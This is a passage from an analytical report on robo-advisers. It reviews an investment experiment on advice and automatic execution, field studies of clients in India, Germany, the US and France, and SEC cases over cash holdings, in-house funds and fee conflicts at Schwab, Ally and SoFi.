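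One group of 256 people invested without advice. A second group of 242 saw a recommendation each week but had to enter it themselves to follow it. For the remaining 244, the software carried out the recommendation unless they overruled it. In the first two groups, people who did nothing kept whatever they held after the previous week's gains and losses.

Each week the computer picked one of three equally likely outcomes, which determined what a pound in each asset became:

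| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Weeks available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cash) | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.90 | 1–10 |
| B | £2.80 | £0.10 | £0.10 | 1–10 |
| C | £0.10 | £2.80 | £0.10 | 4–10 |
| D | £1.20 | £1.20 | £0.36 | 7–10 |

Cash loses a tenth of its value every week, partly to discourage people from doing nothing. B and C break even on average, but each loses 90% in two weeks out of three. An equal mix of the two has the same average return and much less risk, because each £1 invested pays £1.45 in two weeks out of three and 10p in the other.

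A portfolio with 40% in cash and 30% each in B and C pays more than asset D in all three outcomes. D can still look attractive because, compared with any other single asset, it pays more in two of the three.

Portfolios also drift quickly in this market. If someone has £20 in cash and £30 in B, outcome 2 leaves them with £18 in cash and £3 in B, so B's share of the portfolio falls from 60% to 14% in a week.

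### The loss measure

The experiment uses a different formula from the mean-variance one, though a higher γ still means more caution. A week's certainty equivalent, per pound invested, is

CE = (E[x^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

where x is what the pound becomes. (For γ = 1, the formula needs a logarithm instead.) The loss over ten weeks is the product of the weekly certainty equivalents under the best portfolios, minus the product under the portfolios the person chose, times £50:

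L = (CE₁* × … × CE₁₀* − CE₁ × … × CE₁₀) × £50

where the asterisk marks the best portfolio. Someone who always follows the adviser has a loss of zero.

For γ = 2, the certainty equivalent is simply 1 divided by the average of 1/x. Suppose that in weeks four to six a person with this γ holds half in cash and half in the equal mix of B and C. A pound becomes £1.175 with probability 2/3 and £0.50 with probability 1/3. The average of 1/x is (2/3)/1.175 + (1/3)/0.50 = 1.234, so the portfolio is worth 1/1.234, or about £0.810 per pound. The table compares it with some alternatives:

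| Portfolio | Good week | Bad week | Average | Certainty equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cash | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.90 | £0.900 |
| 89% cash, 11% mix (best) | £0.96 | £0.81 | £0.91 | £0.905 |
| Half cash, half mix | £1.18 | £0.50 | £0.95 | £0.810 |
| All mix | £1.45 | £0.10 | £1.00 | £0.264 |

### The results

| | No advice | Advice only | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | £10.00 | £5.37 | £2.55 |
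| 95% confidence interval | £9.19 to £10.81 | £4.61 to £6.14 | £2.00 to £3.10 |
| Rebalanced in the right direction | 19% | 40% | 90% |
| Balanced B against C | 22% | 48% | 95% |
| Money in D, weeks 7–10 | 14% | 6% | 5% |
| Wholly in cash in week ten | 39% | 25% | 0.4% |

(Rebalancing in the right direction means moving to a portfolio with a higher certainty equivalent than the one carried over from the week before.)

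Advice alone reduced the average participant's loss by £4.63, and carrying it out automatically reduced it by another £2.82. These differences are far larger than chance would produce. About 80% of the people in each group had signed up for the market, and the groups had similar characteristics, so the prospect of an adviser did not attract more investors or a different sort of investor.

### Advice and automatic execution

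Automatic execution helped most with weekly tasks. It roughly doubled the rates of correct rebalancing and of balancing B against C. But it made almost no difference to money in D, perhaps because avoiding a bad asset takes no weekly effort once someone has pointed it out.

In a 2023 working paper on the same experiment, Lambrecht and colleagues counted how often people held each asset within 10% of the recommended amount. People who only received advice did so 25% of the time overall and 44% of the time in weeks when they visited the website. With automatic execution, the figures were 82% overall and 71% in weeks with a visit. Forgetting to visit therefore explains only part of the gap. Having the recommended portfolio already in place seems to make people more likely to hold it, even when they visit the website.

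People who have to act on advice themselves often follow it only in part. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, 400 Korean pension savers chose a portfolio, saw one of two fixed AI recommendations and could then revise their choice. About a fifth changed nothing, and the rest made roughly half of the suggested adjustment on average. Overall, 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried through to the final portfolios. The recommendation people saw affected how much risk they took but did not detectably change their Sharpe ratios.

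Among real savers, the gain from automatic execution looks much smaller. Bianchi and Brière calculated what the French savers would have earned if their robo-adviser had rebalanced for them instead of sending alerts. From September 2017 to June 2021, their average cumulative return would have been 12.85% instead of 12.61%. But one saver in twenty would have gained at least 2.9 percentage points a year.

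Two differences probably explain most of the contrast. First, the French savers held funds, whose weights drift slowly, while a neglected portfolio in the experiment could change drastically in a week. Second, Bianchi and Brière compared returns rather than certainty equivalents, and a saver whose portfolio has drifted may earn as much as before while carrying the wrong amount of risk.

In *Do robots make us better investors?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2025), Bianchi argues that this small cost may be justified because people who stay involved can learn. A British trial partly supports the idea that people learn more from practice than from software. In *Robo-Advice for Borrower Repayment Decisions* (2022), Chak, Croxson and colleagues asked people to divide money among several debts and gave some participants software to help. When everyone later worked unaided, the people who had never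 had help had improved the most.

### Whether staying invested was a gain

Lambrecht and colleagues count it as a benefit that fewer people held only cash, because this suggests that advisers keep people in the market. By their own measure, however, holding only cash was a small mistake for a cautious person. At γ = 2, it costs half a penny per pound in each of weeks four to six, while holding half in the risky mix costs nine and a half pence. This person does worse with more than about 20% in the mix than with none.

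The automatic group had almost no all-cash portfolios, but this too is largely a result of the experiment's design. The software never recommended more than 98% in cash, so anyone who didn't override it counted as invested, even with 93% in cash.

The next table extends the calculation to all ten weeks. The last column shows the loss from an adviser that ignored individual preferences and gave everyone the portfolio for γ = 2.

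| γ | Value of the best plan | Loss from holding only cash | Loss from the γ = 2 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £17.98 | £0.55 | £0.19 |
| 2 | £18.26 | £0.82 | 0 |
| 0.8 | £19.52 | £2.09 | £0.71 |
| 0.2 | £25.89 | £8.46 | £6.81 |
| 0 | £50.00 | £32.57 | £30.83 |

The average lottery choice fell between the second and the third, so many participants belonged near the top of this table. They could not have lost £10 by being too cautious. The adviser helped them mainly by stopping them from taking too much risk, or from taking it in B or C alone. Inertia was expensive only for the boldest participants. A person with γ = 2 who invests perfectly for three weeks and then holds half in the mix for the other seven loses £9.85, almost exactly the average loss without advice.

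### What copying the preference contributed

The last column shows that for people with a γ of 0.8 or more, one standard portfolio, properly balanced and maintained, would have left them less than £1 worse off than the personal one. Most of what they gained from the adviser could therefore have come from software that used no information about them. The experiment can't test this directly because no group received standard advice or advice calibrated to somebody else.

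Personal calibration matters much more for bold investors, but a single lottery choice is least reliable as a basis for calibrating their advice. Moving from lottery 3 to lottery 4 raises the recommended holding of risky assets in weeks four to ten from 24% to 81%. Suppose a person whose true γ is 0.8 picks lottery 4 on a whim. The adviser's portfolio is worth 82p per pound a week to this person, compared with 91p for the right portfolio and 90p for cash. Automatic execution would apply the mistake in full every week, while a person who only partly followed the advice would be harmed less.

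The lotteries also contained an error. The safe payout should have been 740 points, but participants saw 760 (95p). With that payout, no value of γ makes lottery 2 the best choice, because the safe payout is worth more when γ is above about 0.9 and lottery 3 is worth more when it is below. People who picked lottery 2 either had preferences that the formula cannot represent or made a mistake, and the adviser treated them all as having a γ of 2. Lambrecht and colleagues consider the error minor because very cautious people should hold nearly the same portfolio whatever their exact γ. They are right about the advice, but choosing lottery 2 still doesn't reliably measure a person's risk preferences.

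The loss measure cannot detect any of these errors, because it is circular: it grades every portfolio with the γ that the adviser used. Some results escape this circularity. Every consistent investor does better without D, and every risk-averse investor who holds both cash and risky assets does better with equal amounts of B and C. The adviser's success on these two tests is real whatever the participants' true γ, though it is success at avoiding errors and not at copying a preference. (The researchers had not planned the test of B against C in advance.)

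Chak and colleagues avoided the problem by asking participants to divide a payment among debts, a task whose best answer minimises interest and fees whatever the borrower's risk preferences. Participants working alone missed 21.9% of the possible savings. Using free software that filled in the best answer cut this by 19.6 percentage points, and only 5.7% of users changed the answer. Prefilled advice can therefore help a great deal, as measured against an independent standard, but participants declined the free software in about a quarter of the problems.

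### An artificial market

In the experiment, cash lost 10% a week and the risky mix lost 90% one week in three. No saver faces returns this extreme. They make every error expensive, and after ten weeks the average participant had £19.22 left of the original £50.

Lambrecht and colleagues say that their results should not be used to predict gains in real markets. Yet they also say that a saving of almost £7.50 on £50 should easily cover a robo-adviser's fee, which is usually below 1%. The comparison isn't meaningful, because the £7.50 depends on payouts they invented, while the fee is what real robo-advisers charge. The direction of the effects and the way people behaved may still carry over to real markets.

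One participant with the automatic adviser stubbornly kept overruling it, emailing the researchers that "Asset D is clearly the most attractive of the choices" and promising to continue until its choices matched. About a third of the people in the automatic group who visited the site came to change the portfolio, and the rest came to check or confirm it.

### Overruling the adviser after a bad week

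People in the automatic group departed further from the recommended portfolio after a week in which every risky asset had lost money. Lambrecht and colleagues measured the departure by adding up the squared differences between each asset's actual and recommended share of the portfolio. Among people who visited the site, a bad week raised this figure by 0.05. For someone who would otherwise have followed the advice exactly, that is like moving 18% of the portfolio between cash and the risky mix. With advice only, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.

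The measure does not distinguish people who moved into cash from people who took more risk to win their money back. It also does not show that they regretted trusting the software, since nobody knows what they would have held without it. After a bad week, some participants apparently lost confidence in the adviser, while others lost confidence in their own judgment. In the automatic group in the 2023 working paper, people who had followed the advice before a bad week were about six points less likely to follow it afterwards, but people who had ignored it were 22 points more likely to.

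The French savers reacted similarly to falling markets, rebalancing after only 22.5% of alerts, compared with 48% in other periods. An adviser that clients could not overrule would prevent this, but fewer people might accept it. In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms* (Gaudeul and Giannetti, 2023), people traded in an artificial stock market for three weeks, with and without an algorithm, and then chose whether to adopt it. Few did, but people were more willing to adopt it when they could override its decisions.

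## What happened to real clients

Researchers have followed robo-adviser clients in India, Germany, the United States and France. Most of these clients ended up with better-diversified portfolios, and some also took more risk. Better diversification helps anyone who dislikes risk, but the extra risk helped only the clients it suited.

### An Indian broker's portfolio tool

*The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2019) studied a tool that a brokerage firm in India offered its clients. The tool started with the shares a client already owned, and the client could add others from a list of up to 15 chosen by the broker. It applied the mean-variance formula to past prices and proposed new amounts of each share to hold. The client could then make all the trades with one click.

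People who used the tool resembled the broker's other clients in age, gender and trading experience. But they had more money with the broker and had already earned better returns for the risk they took, so comparing users with non-users would make the tool look better than it was. The researchers instead compared each user's results before and after they started using the tool. This removes the effect of permanent differences between people, but not of a sudden change in a person, such as a decision to take investing more seriously.

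To deal with that problem, D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in a working-paper version, used calls that the broker's human advisers made to promote the tool. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who missed a call on the same day and did not use the tool in the next 30 days. Missing a call is probably mostly chance, but clients who answered still chose whether to use the tool, so some self-selection remains. The results agreed with those of the simpler comparison.

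The benefit depended on how many different stocks a client had owned. Clients who had owned fewer than five became more diversified, their volatility fell, and their returns improved relative to the market. For clients who had owned more than ten, diversification barely changed. They traded more and paid more in trading fees, but their average performance stayed the same. They often ended up with fewer stocks, apparently because the tool recommended selling those it would have bet against if short selling had been possible.

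Simple arithmetic explains why the first few extra shares matter most. If a client splits money equally among N shares, each with volatility σ, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the portfolio's volatility is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

If each share has a volatility of 40% and the correlation between any two is 0.25, a portfolio of three shares has a volatility of 28% and a portfolio of ten has 23%. Going from ten shares to 20 lowers it only to 21%.

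The tool also reduced, but did not eliminate, three costly habits: selling winners while keeping losers, buying shares that have just risen, and trading mainly the best and worst performers in a portfolio. Part of the improvement may be automatic, because trades proposed by an optimiser don't follow these habits, whether or not the client has learned to avoid them. The study measured risk, returns and behaviour, but not welfare.

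### Clients of a German bank

In *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024) examined clients' portfolios after a large retail bank in Germany introduced a robo-adviser. Clients who used it took significantly more financial risk. They also diversified more, held less of their money in domestic investments, moved towards index funds and paid lower fees. A rise in their returns could therefore come from any of these changes, only some of which would benefit a very cautious client.

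Many bank clients also manage an account themselves, where they could copy the robo-adviser's approach or undo it. Hackethal, Loos and Previtero planned to study such spillovers, and Bianchi and Brière cite a 2020 version of the paper on the subject.

Scheurle (2016) found that inviting clients to use robo-advice made them more likely to enter the stock market. At the time, only 14% of German adults invested in it. Whether entering was good for these clients depends on what they would otherwise have done with the money and when they needed it.

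### Vanguard clients near retirement

In *The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising*, Rossi and Utkus (2024) studied the records of 55,202 American Vanguard clients who had managed their own investments until they joined the company's hybrid service between 2015 and 2017. (Utkus worked for Vanguard until 2020.) The clients' median age was 65, and the median client had $407,652 invested.

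The service asked about goals, risk tolerance and time horizon, and assigned each client to one of five paths that change the mix of assets over time. A human adviser explained the plan before the client joined. After that, the software checked the portfolio every quarter and traded if it had moved far from its target. The table gives average holdings for clients who stayed at least six months:

| | One month before joining | Six months after |
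|---|---|---|
| Shares | 56% | 59% |
| Bonds | 25% | 39% |
| Cash | 19% | 2% |
| Index funds, as a fraction of fund holdings | 46% | 81% |
| International funds, as a fraction of fund holdings | 11% | 31% |
| Yearly cost of the funds | 0.23% | 0.10% |

To measure the effect on risk, Rossi and Utkus compared clients' portfolios six months before and six months after joining. They avoided the last few months before joining because many clients built up cash then, which would have made their old portfolios look worse than usual. They estimated expected returns from a market model, as Calvet and colleagues had done for Swedish households.

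Expected return above the safe rate fell slightly, from 3.22% to 3.03% a year, while volatility fell from 9.29% to 7.82%. The average Sharpe ratio rose from 0.329 to 0.382. It rose by almost the same amount among clients who appeared to keep nearly all their savings with Vanguard, so accounts elsewhere probably did not offset the improvement. Rossi and Utkus (2020), in an earlier version, also attributed the better performance mainly to lower risk.

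A rough calculation turns these averages into certainty equivalents. For each unit of γ, the drop in volatility is worth about 0.13 percentage points a year. A client with γ = 4 gains 0.50 points from lower risk and loses 0.19 points of expected return, a net gain of 0.31. But these return estimates leave out fees. Vanguard charged most clients 0.30% a year for advice, which is 0.17 points more than they saved on fund costs. That leaves the client with γ = 4 about 0.14 points ahead, and a client with γ below about 2.9 slightly behind.

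Clients also saved about six hours a year once they had got used to the service. Rossi and Utkus value this time at $431, assuming that these clients still work and earn $72 an hour, although many must have retired.

The Sharpe ratio rose most for clients who had held few shares, and by almost 0.3 for those who had held none. But a portfolio entirely in cash has a Sharpe ratio near zero, so almost any mix of funds will raise it. Cash may still be better for a person who needs the money next year, despite its lower Sharpe ratio.

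Rossi and Utkus call their results descriptive, not causal, because clients chose to join. Still, the software picked the new portfolios, so a client's change of mind cannot easily explain what they contained. It is less clear what clients would have held without the software. People with the most to gain were also more likely to join and less likely to leave, so the average effect would probably be smaller for people who turned the service down.

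The service also made clients' portfolios more alike. A year before joining, the middle 80% of clients held between 25% and 100% in shares. A year after joining, the range was 40% to 85%. Under the portfolio rule with the market figures used so far, the old range corresponds to a γ of roughly 2 to 7.8, and the new one to 2.3 to 4.9. Perhaps the old holdings exaggerated how much clients' preferences differed, or perhaps five paths are too few to reflect the differences.

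### Small investors at Wealthfront

On 7 July 2015, Wealthfront cut the minimum for opening an account from $5,000 to $500. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, used this change to study people who had been unable or unwilling to invest $5,000. Their data were weekly deposit records from December 2014 to February 2016.

The cut brought in middle-class investors, but not the poorest fifth of Americans. Reher and Sokolinski define middle class as having between $1,000 and $42,000 in liquid assets, which covers the second and third fifths of the American distribution. The middle-class share of new clients was roughly double the share among existing clients, a difference of 16 percentage points.

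More than half of the existing middle-class clients had opened their accounts with exactly $5,000, the old minimum, so it had clearly been a constraint. That pattern disappeared right after the minimum was cut. The increase does not seem to have come from targeted advertising or at the expense of competitors, and 98% of the new clients kept their accounts open for the rest of the study.

This is strong evidence that the lower minimum caused people to join. To find out whether these new clients gained, Reher and Sokolinski needed to know what the clients would have held otherwise. They used a free Wealthfront tool that reviewed people's existing brokerage accounts and showed them the portfolio they would get by joining. This gave 1,913 pairs of portfolios, each made up of one the person managed and one the software would have chosen for them. About 45% of these people never joined, so the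 comparison also includes people whom the offer did not persuade.

Wealthfront's portfolios had an expected return about two percentage points a year higher than people's own portfolios. Their volatility from poor diversification was 11 points lower, and their Sharpe ratio was 0.30 higher. The median person had put only 8% of their own portfolio into exchange-traded funds that track a broad index, and most of the rest into individual shares and actively managed funds.

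The extra two points of expected return are less certain than the lower risk. They come from holding more bonds and more *value shares*, which are cheap relative to figures in the company's accounts. Both earned extra returns between 1960 and 2017, and the calculation assumes that they will keep doing so.

Reher and Sokolinski then put the two kinds of portfolio into a model of a person's working life, with uncertain earnings and a choice each year of how much to save and invest. In the model, the lower minimum benefited the people it brought in as much as being able to spend 0.77% more every year would have under the old minimum. The gain was 1.68% for people over 55 and 0.58% for those aged 35 or under, most of whom would soon have saved enough to meet the old minimum anyway.

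In the model, removing just the better diversification reduces the gain by 70%, and so does removing just the exposure to bonds. The two reductions add up to more than 100% because each advantage is worth more when the client has the other. Changing the exposure to the stock market as a whole makes almost no difference, because these investors already had plenty of it.

But this welfare gain is for model investors, who all have a γ of 4 and correctly choose how much of their savings to entrust to the robo-adviser. The model therefore shows how much a better set of investments benefits someone who takes the right amount of risk, but it does not test whether Wealthfront's questionnaire measured the right amount for any client.

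### French employee savings

Bianchi and Brière tracked savers in the French employee plans from January 2016 to June 2021. The robo-adviser in these plans sends alerts but leaves the trades to the client. Brière works for Amundi, the asset manager whose records they used. By November 2018 the robo-adviser was available to 646,884 employees. About 190,000 had started to sign up, but only 14,635 had joined. The study mainly compares those who joined with a sample of those who started to sign up and then declined.

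Joining was associated with a rise of three percentage points in the fraction held in shares, from an average of 22%. Yearly returns after fund fees rose by 2.6 points relative to the comparison group, a very large effect when the average return was 3%. (The robo-adviser itself cost the average saver only about €15 a year.)

The increase in the fraction held in shares explains little of the gain in returns. If the equity premium is 5% a year, holding three more percentage points of a portfolio in shares adds 0.15 points a year to the expected return. When Bianchi and Brière adjusted for the fraction held in shares, the gain fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points.

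They attribute almost half of the gain to rebalancing. To isolate its effect, they compared savers who joined with 1,295 people who had declined the service but whose allocation to shares was already within five percentage points of the robot's recommendation. Joining would have changed these people's portfolios very little at first, so any later difference in returns should come mainly from rebalancing. Savers who joined earned 1.2 percentage points a year more than this group.

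The alerts changed behaviour. Bianchi and Brière worked out when the people who declined would have received an alert, and compared the two groups in those months. Savers who received a real alert were 29 percentage points more likely to rebalance. Their holdings of shares ended up 4.6 points closer to the target than those of the people who had declined, whose holdings tended to drift further from it.

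However, it is hard to see how this could add 1.2 points a year. If a saver has 4.6% more of their money in shares for a whole year, shares have to beat the alternative by 26 points to add that much. Savers also kept control of rebalancing, and did it after only 44% of alerts. If that was worth 1.2 points, acting on every alert should have added a good deal more. Yet Bianchi and Brière calculate that automatic rebalancing would have added just 0.025% a year, or 0.054% according to a later part of the same paper. The higher figure fits their cumulative returns better. Their calculation counts only the effect on the following month's return, so it may be too low. But some of the 1.2 points probably comes from other differences between people who joined and people who declined.

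The estimates also vary with the comparison group:

| Savers who joined, compared with | Extra fraction in shares | Extra yearly return |
|---|---|---|
| People who declined but already held a similar portfolio | 1.1 points | 1.2 points |
| All who began to sign up and declined | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| People who were offered the service and showed no interest | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| People whose employer did not offer it | 5.1 | 4.2 |

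Another test used the share of a saver's colleagues who had joined to predict whether the saver would join too. It gave an extra return of 6.2 points, though colleagues can influence each other's investments in other ways. In the 2021 version, which covered only September 2016 to November 2018, Bianchi and Brière estimated 5.4 points.

All these figures depend on how markets behaved in a few particular years. Bianchi and Brière argue that the gain was not luck, because they get the same 2.6 points when they replace each fund's return with the return predicted by its exposure to broad market factors. But that prediction uses the factors' actual returns in those years. When they assume constant expected returns instead, the gain shrinks to between 0.5 and 1 point a year, which is a better guide for someone joining today.

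Savers responded to alerts less than half as often in the falling markets of late 2018 and early 2020 as at other times. But those who did rebalance followed the robot's recommendation about 85% of the time, regardless of market conditions. The typical failure was therefore to do nothing, which leaves a saver with too few shares after a fall but is much less harmful than selling in a panic.

### Which savers gained, and whose caution counted

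A newer analysis of the same French data shows how copying a stated preference can affect different groups. Bianchi and Brière (2026), in *Can Robot-Advising Reduce Inequalities?*, found that savers who had held no shares raised their holding by 13.5 percentage points after joining, while those who had held 22.5% raised it by 1.3. The returns of younger and poorer savers rose most:

| Saver | Rise in yearly return after joining |
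|---|---|
| Aged 36 | 3.3 points |
| Aged 54 | 2.1 |
| €845 in the plan | 3.5 |
| €16,800 in the plan | 2.0 |
| Man | 2.9 |
| Woman | 2.0 |

Savers whose earlier returns had been low (0.2% a year) gained 6.0 percentage points, while those whose earlier returns had been high (8.7%) gained 1.2. This difference is probably exaggerated, because some of the low returns were due to bad luck and the main comparison does not adjust for the recovery of similar savers who declined the service.

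Before the service began, women and men held about the same fraction in shares and earned about the same returns. Afterwards, men could expect to earn about 0.4 percentage points a year more than women, which bears on whether robo-advisers should copy preferences. The robot did not take gender into account. It used a saver's time horizon and a risk index, which combined stated risk tolerance with financial knowledge. Women scored lower on the index, so the robot recommended that they hold a smaller fraction in shares. Women were also less likely to join, especially when the robot proposed more shares.

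This gap may not have harmed the women. If their answers reflected a real dislike of risk, the robot corrected portfolios that had been too risky for them, or at least avoided making those portfolios riskier. But Bianchi and Brière point out that women tend to be less confident about financial questions, which may lower their scores even when they are equally willing to take risk. In that case, the software gave women a lower expected return because they were less confident. It is impossible to tell from the data which explanation is right, because they include each saver's overall score but neither the separate answers nor an independent measure of γ.

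### Better portfolios or more risk

Across these studies, the gains that do not depend on a client's γ come mainly from diversification:

| Source of gain | Evidence | Does it help whatever the client's γ? |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification | Lower volatility for Indian clients with few shares, for Vanguard clients and in Wealthfront's proposed portfolios | Yes, for anyone who dislikes risk |
| Cheaper funds | 0.13 points a year at Vanguard; lower fees in Germany | Yes, if the saving exceeds the adviser's own fee |
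| Fewer trading mistakes | Weaker biases in India; French savers closer to their targets | Mostly, but staying near a target helps only if the target is right |
| More shares | More risk in Germany; three points more in shares in France and at Vanguard | No |

A small increase in shares gets more attention than it deserves. With the market figures used so far, when the portion held in shares rises from 22% to 25%, a client with γ = 4 gains about 0.08% a year and a client with γ = 12 loses about 0.07%. Buying shares for the first time matters more. A French saver with γ = 4 who went from no shares to 13.5% would gain 0.58% a year, and under the portfolio rule the move would help anyone with a γ below about 29, which is almost everyone. Savers with no shares therefore nearly always gain from taking some risk, as long as they can leave the money invested.

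None of the five studies tests whether copying clients' risk preferences helped them. The Indian clients who held few shares would have gained from almost any diversified portfolio. Wealthfront's adjustments for age and wealth added value in Reher and Sokolinski's model, but these depend on a client's circumstances, which an adviser can learn without measuring risk aversion.

The data are also older than the publication dates. The Wealthfront deposit data end in early 2016, the Vanguard records in 2017 and the French records in 2021. Clients gained more when their previous portfolios were worse, so people who already own cheap index funds may gain less now.

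Published returns of commercial robo-advisers are more recent, but they don't include what clients held before. In Condor Capital's figures for 2020 to 2022, the typical robo-adviser had nearly the same return as its benchmark. A client who already holds a similar mix of assets at low cost therefore has little to gain except help with rebalancing and staying invested.

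## Fees, cash holdings and the adviser's own interests

An adviser can estimate a client's risk aversion, γ, correctly and still profit at the client's expense. The estimate determines how much risk the client takes, but the adviser still chooses which company's funds to buy, which bank holds the cash, where to send the trades and how much to charge.

### How robo-advisers earn money

Most robo-advisers charge a percentage of the client's account. Blake (2026), in *AI Advisory Tools at Schwab and Vanguard Spare Advisors*, puts the median at 0.25% a year, compared with about 1% for human advisers. A percentage fee gives the adviser little reason to misjudge γ, because the rate is the same for cautious and risky portfolios. But it rewards the adviser for keeping money in the account. If a client withdraws $10,000 to pay off a credit card, the adviser loses $25 a year at the median fee, however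 much interest the client saves.

Schwab charges no advisory fee for its standard robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios. According to Schwab's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, the company earns money from the portfolios in other ways. Its fund business collects management fees on the Schwab funds in the portfolios, and outside fund companies pay Schwab for services to their shareholders. Its bank takes the portfolios' cash as deposits. Trading firms also pay Schwab for sending them the clients' orders (*payment for order flow*).

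A company that earns more from its own fund than from a rival's has a reason to choose its own, even if the rival's is cheaper. Payment for order flow rewards a broker for trading often, and for sending trades to the firm that pays the most instead of the one that offers clients the best price. In October 2026, *Schwab Implements Fees on ETF Providers* (Brin, 2026) reported that Schwab had introduced platform fees for outside issuers of exchange-traded funds. If some issuers pay more than others, Schwab will have another reason to favour certain funds.

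A client's risk score can also affect the firm's profits. In Schwab's sample portfolios, an aggressive 30-year-old holds 6.9% in cash and a retired 65-year-old holds 15%. If Schwab's bank makes one percentage point on deposits, a $100,000 account earns it $69 a year from the first client and $150 from the second. A firm that profits from clients' cash in this way would gain by overestimating their risk aversion, γ. A firm whose in-house share funds charge more than its bond funds would gain by underestimating γ, which usually harms the client more. However, none of the enforcement cases below was based on a falsified risk score.

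### The cost of idle cash

Suppose a portfolio holds 10% in cash, which earns four percentage points less than the rest. The cash then lowers the portfolio's return by 0.10 × 4, or 0.4 percentage points a year. On a $40,000 account, that is more than the median robo-adviser's fee:

| Cost | Per year | Percentage of account |
|---|---|---|
| Median robo-adviser's fee | $100 | 0.25% |
| 10% in cash earning 4 points less | $160 | 0.40% |
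| Schwab's premium service, with a human planner | $360 | 0.90% |
| Typical human adviser's fee | $400 | 1.00% |

(Schwab's premium service also costs $300 to set up. Because its monthly fee is a flat $30, it costs less than 0.25% a year on accounts above $144,000.)

The gap between cash and the rest of the portfolio is smaller for a cautious client, who holds more bonds. But such a client also holds more cash. The next table estimates the cost for Schwab's three sample clients, assuming that shares earn five points more than cash and bonds one point more:

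| Sample client | Shares | Bonds | Cash | Return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive investor, 30 | 88% | 5.1% | 6.9% | 0.33% |
| Parent saving for college costs, 40 | 58% | 31.5% | 10.5% | 0.38% |
| Retired investor, 65 | 25% | 60% | 15% | 0.33% |

Much of this lost return is not a loss of welfare, because a client with more cash also takes less risk. Suppose the adviser works out the right mix of shares and safe assets but applies it to only part of the account, leaving a fraction c in cash. The client's holding of shares falls from w* to (1 − c) × w*. By the cost formula, the loss is

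(γ/2) × σ² × (c × w*)² = c² × (the gain from investing)

A client with 10% in cash loses only 1% of the gain from investing. If the client's risk aversion γ is 4, the loss is about 0.01% a year. Holding a fraction c in cash has the same effect as overestimating γ by a factor of 1/(1 − c), so this client receives the portfolio of someone with a γ of 4.4.

That calculation assumes that the cash earns the full safe rate. If the adviser's bank pays one percentage point less, the client loses another 0.1% a year, whatever their γ. For most clients, the interest rate on the cash therefore matters more than the missed returns on shares. Very bold clients are the exception, since someone with γ = 1, who would otherwise hold only shares, loses 0.26% a year by holding 10% in cash even at the full safe rate.

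From 1 June 2026, Schwab paid 3.21% on its robo-adviser's cash, a rate it sets each month to match the yield on one of its government money market funds. At that rate, most clients lose little interest by holding cash, although Schwab acknowledges that some alternatives pay more. Shaw (2026), in *RIAs working with Schwab get higher-yielding option for clients' cash*, says uninvested cash is a lucrative business for brokers and that AI now threatens it, presumably because software can find clients a better rate.

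### Cash at Schwab and Ally

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment advisers, has brought two cases over robo-advisers' cash holdings. The firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, as in the other cases described here.

From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held, and advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory or hidden fees. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), the company's own analyses showed that under most market conditions, holding this cash would lower clients' returns for the same risk, which would leave them worse off however risk-averse they were. Schwab's bank lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest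 it paid clients.

The law firm Manatt's *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors* adds that Schwab had set the cash allocations in advance to meet minimum revenue targets. Under some market conditions, the allocations could lower returns by about as much as a typical advisory fee. Schwab paid $187 million (a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest), and the SEC directed the money to harmed clients.

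Schwab now warns clients that the way it earns income from their cash lowers their returns in some market conditions, such as when riskier assets do better than cash.

Ally Invest, part of the American company Ally Financial, began offering a robo-adviser with no advisory fee in September 2019. It put 30% of each of these accounts in cash and told clients that this was a buffer against risk. The SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026) found that the company had chosen 30% partly to replace the fee income. An outside broker deposited the cash at several banks, including Ally's own, and passed part of the interest to Ally's brokerage. Ally's bank also earned interest by lending out the deposits it received.

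Ally also told clients that it managed their portfolios by "Modern Portfolio Theory", which began with Markowitz's mean-variance analysis, but it applied the theory only to the 70% of each account not held in cash. If its software had correctly chosen 49% in shares for a client with γ = 4, the client would have had 34% of the whole account in shares, the right holding for someone with a γ of 5.7. By the formula above, the client would lose 9% of the gain from investing, or 0.11% a year, plus 0.3% a year for every percentage point by which the interest on the cash falls short of the safe rate.

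This was the default account for new clients until September 2022, and Ally did not properly disclose the conflict until August 2025. Ally paid $500,000, about $6 for each of its 79,943 advisory clients, and the money went to the US Treasury. Manatt notes that the SEC made no finding that investors were harmed. By the calculation here, many probably were, though each loss may have been small.

### In-house funds at SoFi

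On 12 April 2019, the robo-adviser SoFi Wealth sold funds run by other companies from about 20,000 client accounts and bought two new funds sponsored by its parent company. The new funds were on their second day of trading, and the clients' money made them easier to trade and more attractive to the market. According to the SEC (2021), SoFi Wealth had not told clients that it preferred its parent's funds or that it would use client money to help launch them. The sales had tax consequences for many clients, which SoFi Wealth had not considered. It paid $300,000, or about $15 per account.

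A switch like this can leave a client's mix of shares and bonds almost unchanged, so a test of whether the portfolio still matches γ would not detect it. Another robo-adviser paid $300,000 after using clients' money to start its own fund and making false claims about rebalancing, according to Mondaq's *Roboadviser Settles SEC Charges for Deceiving Investors*.

### Promises about tax

Several robo-advisers offer *tax-loss harvesting*. The software sells a fund that has fallen in value, so that the client can use the loss to reduce their tax bill, and buys a similar fund to keep the portfolio's risk about the same. However, American tax rules disallow the loss if the client buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days of the sale, which is called a *wash sale*.

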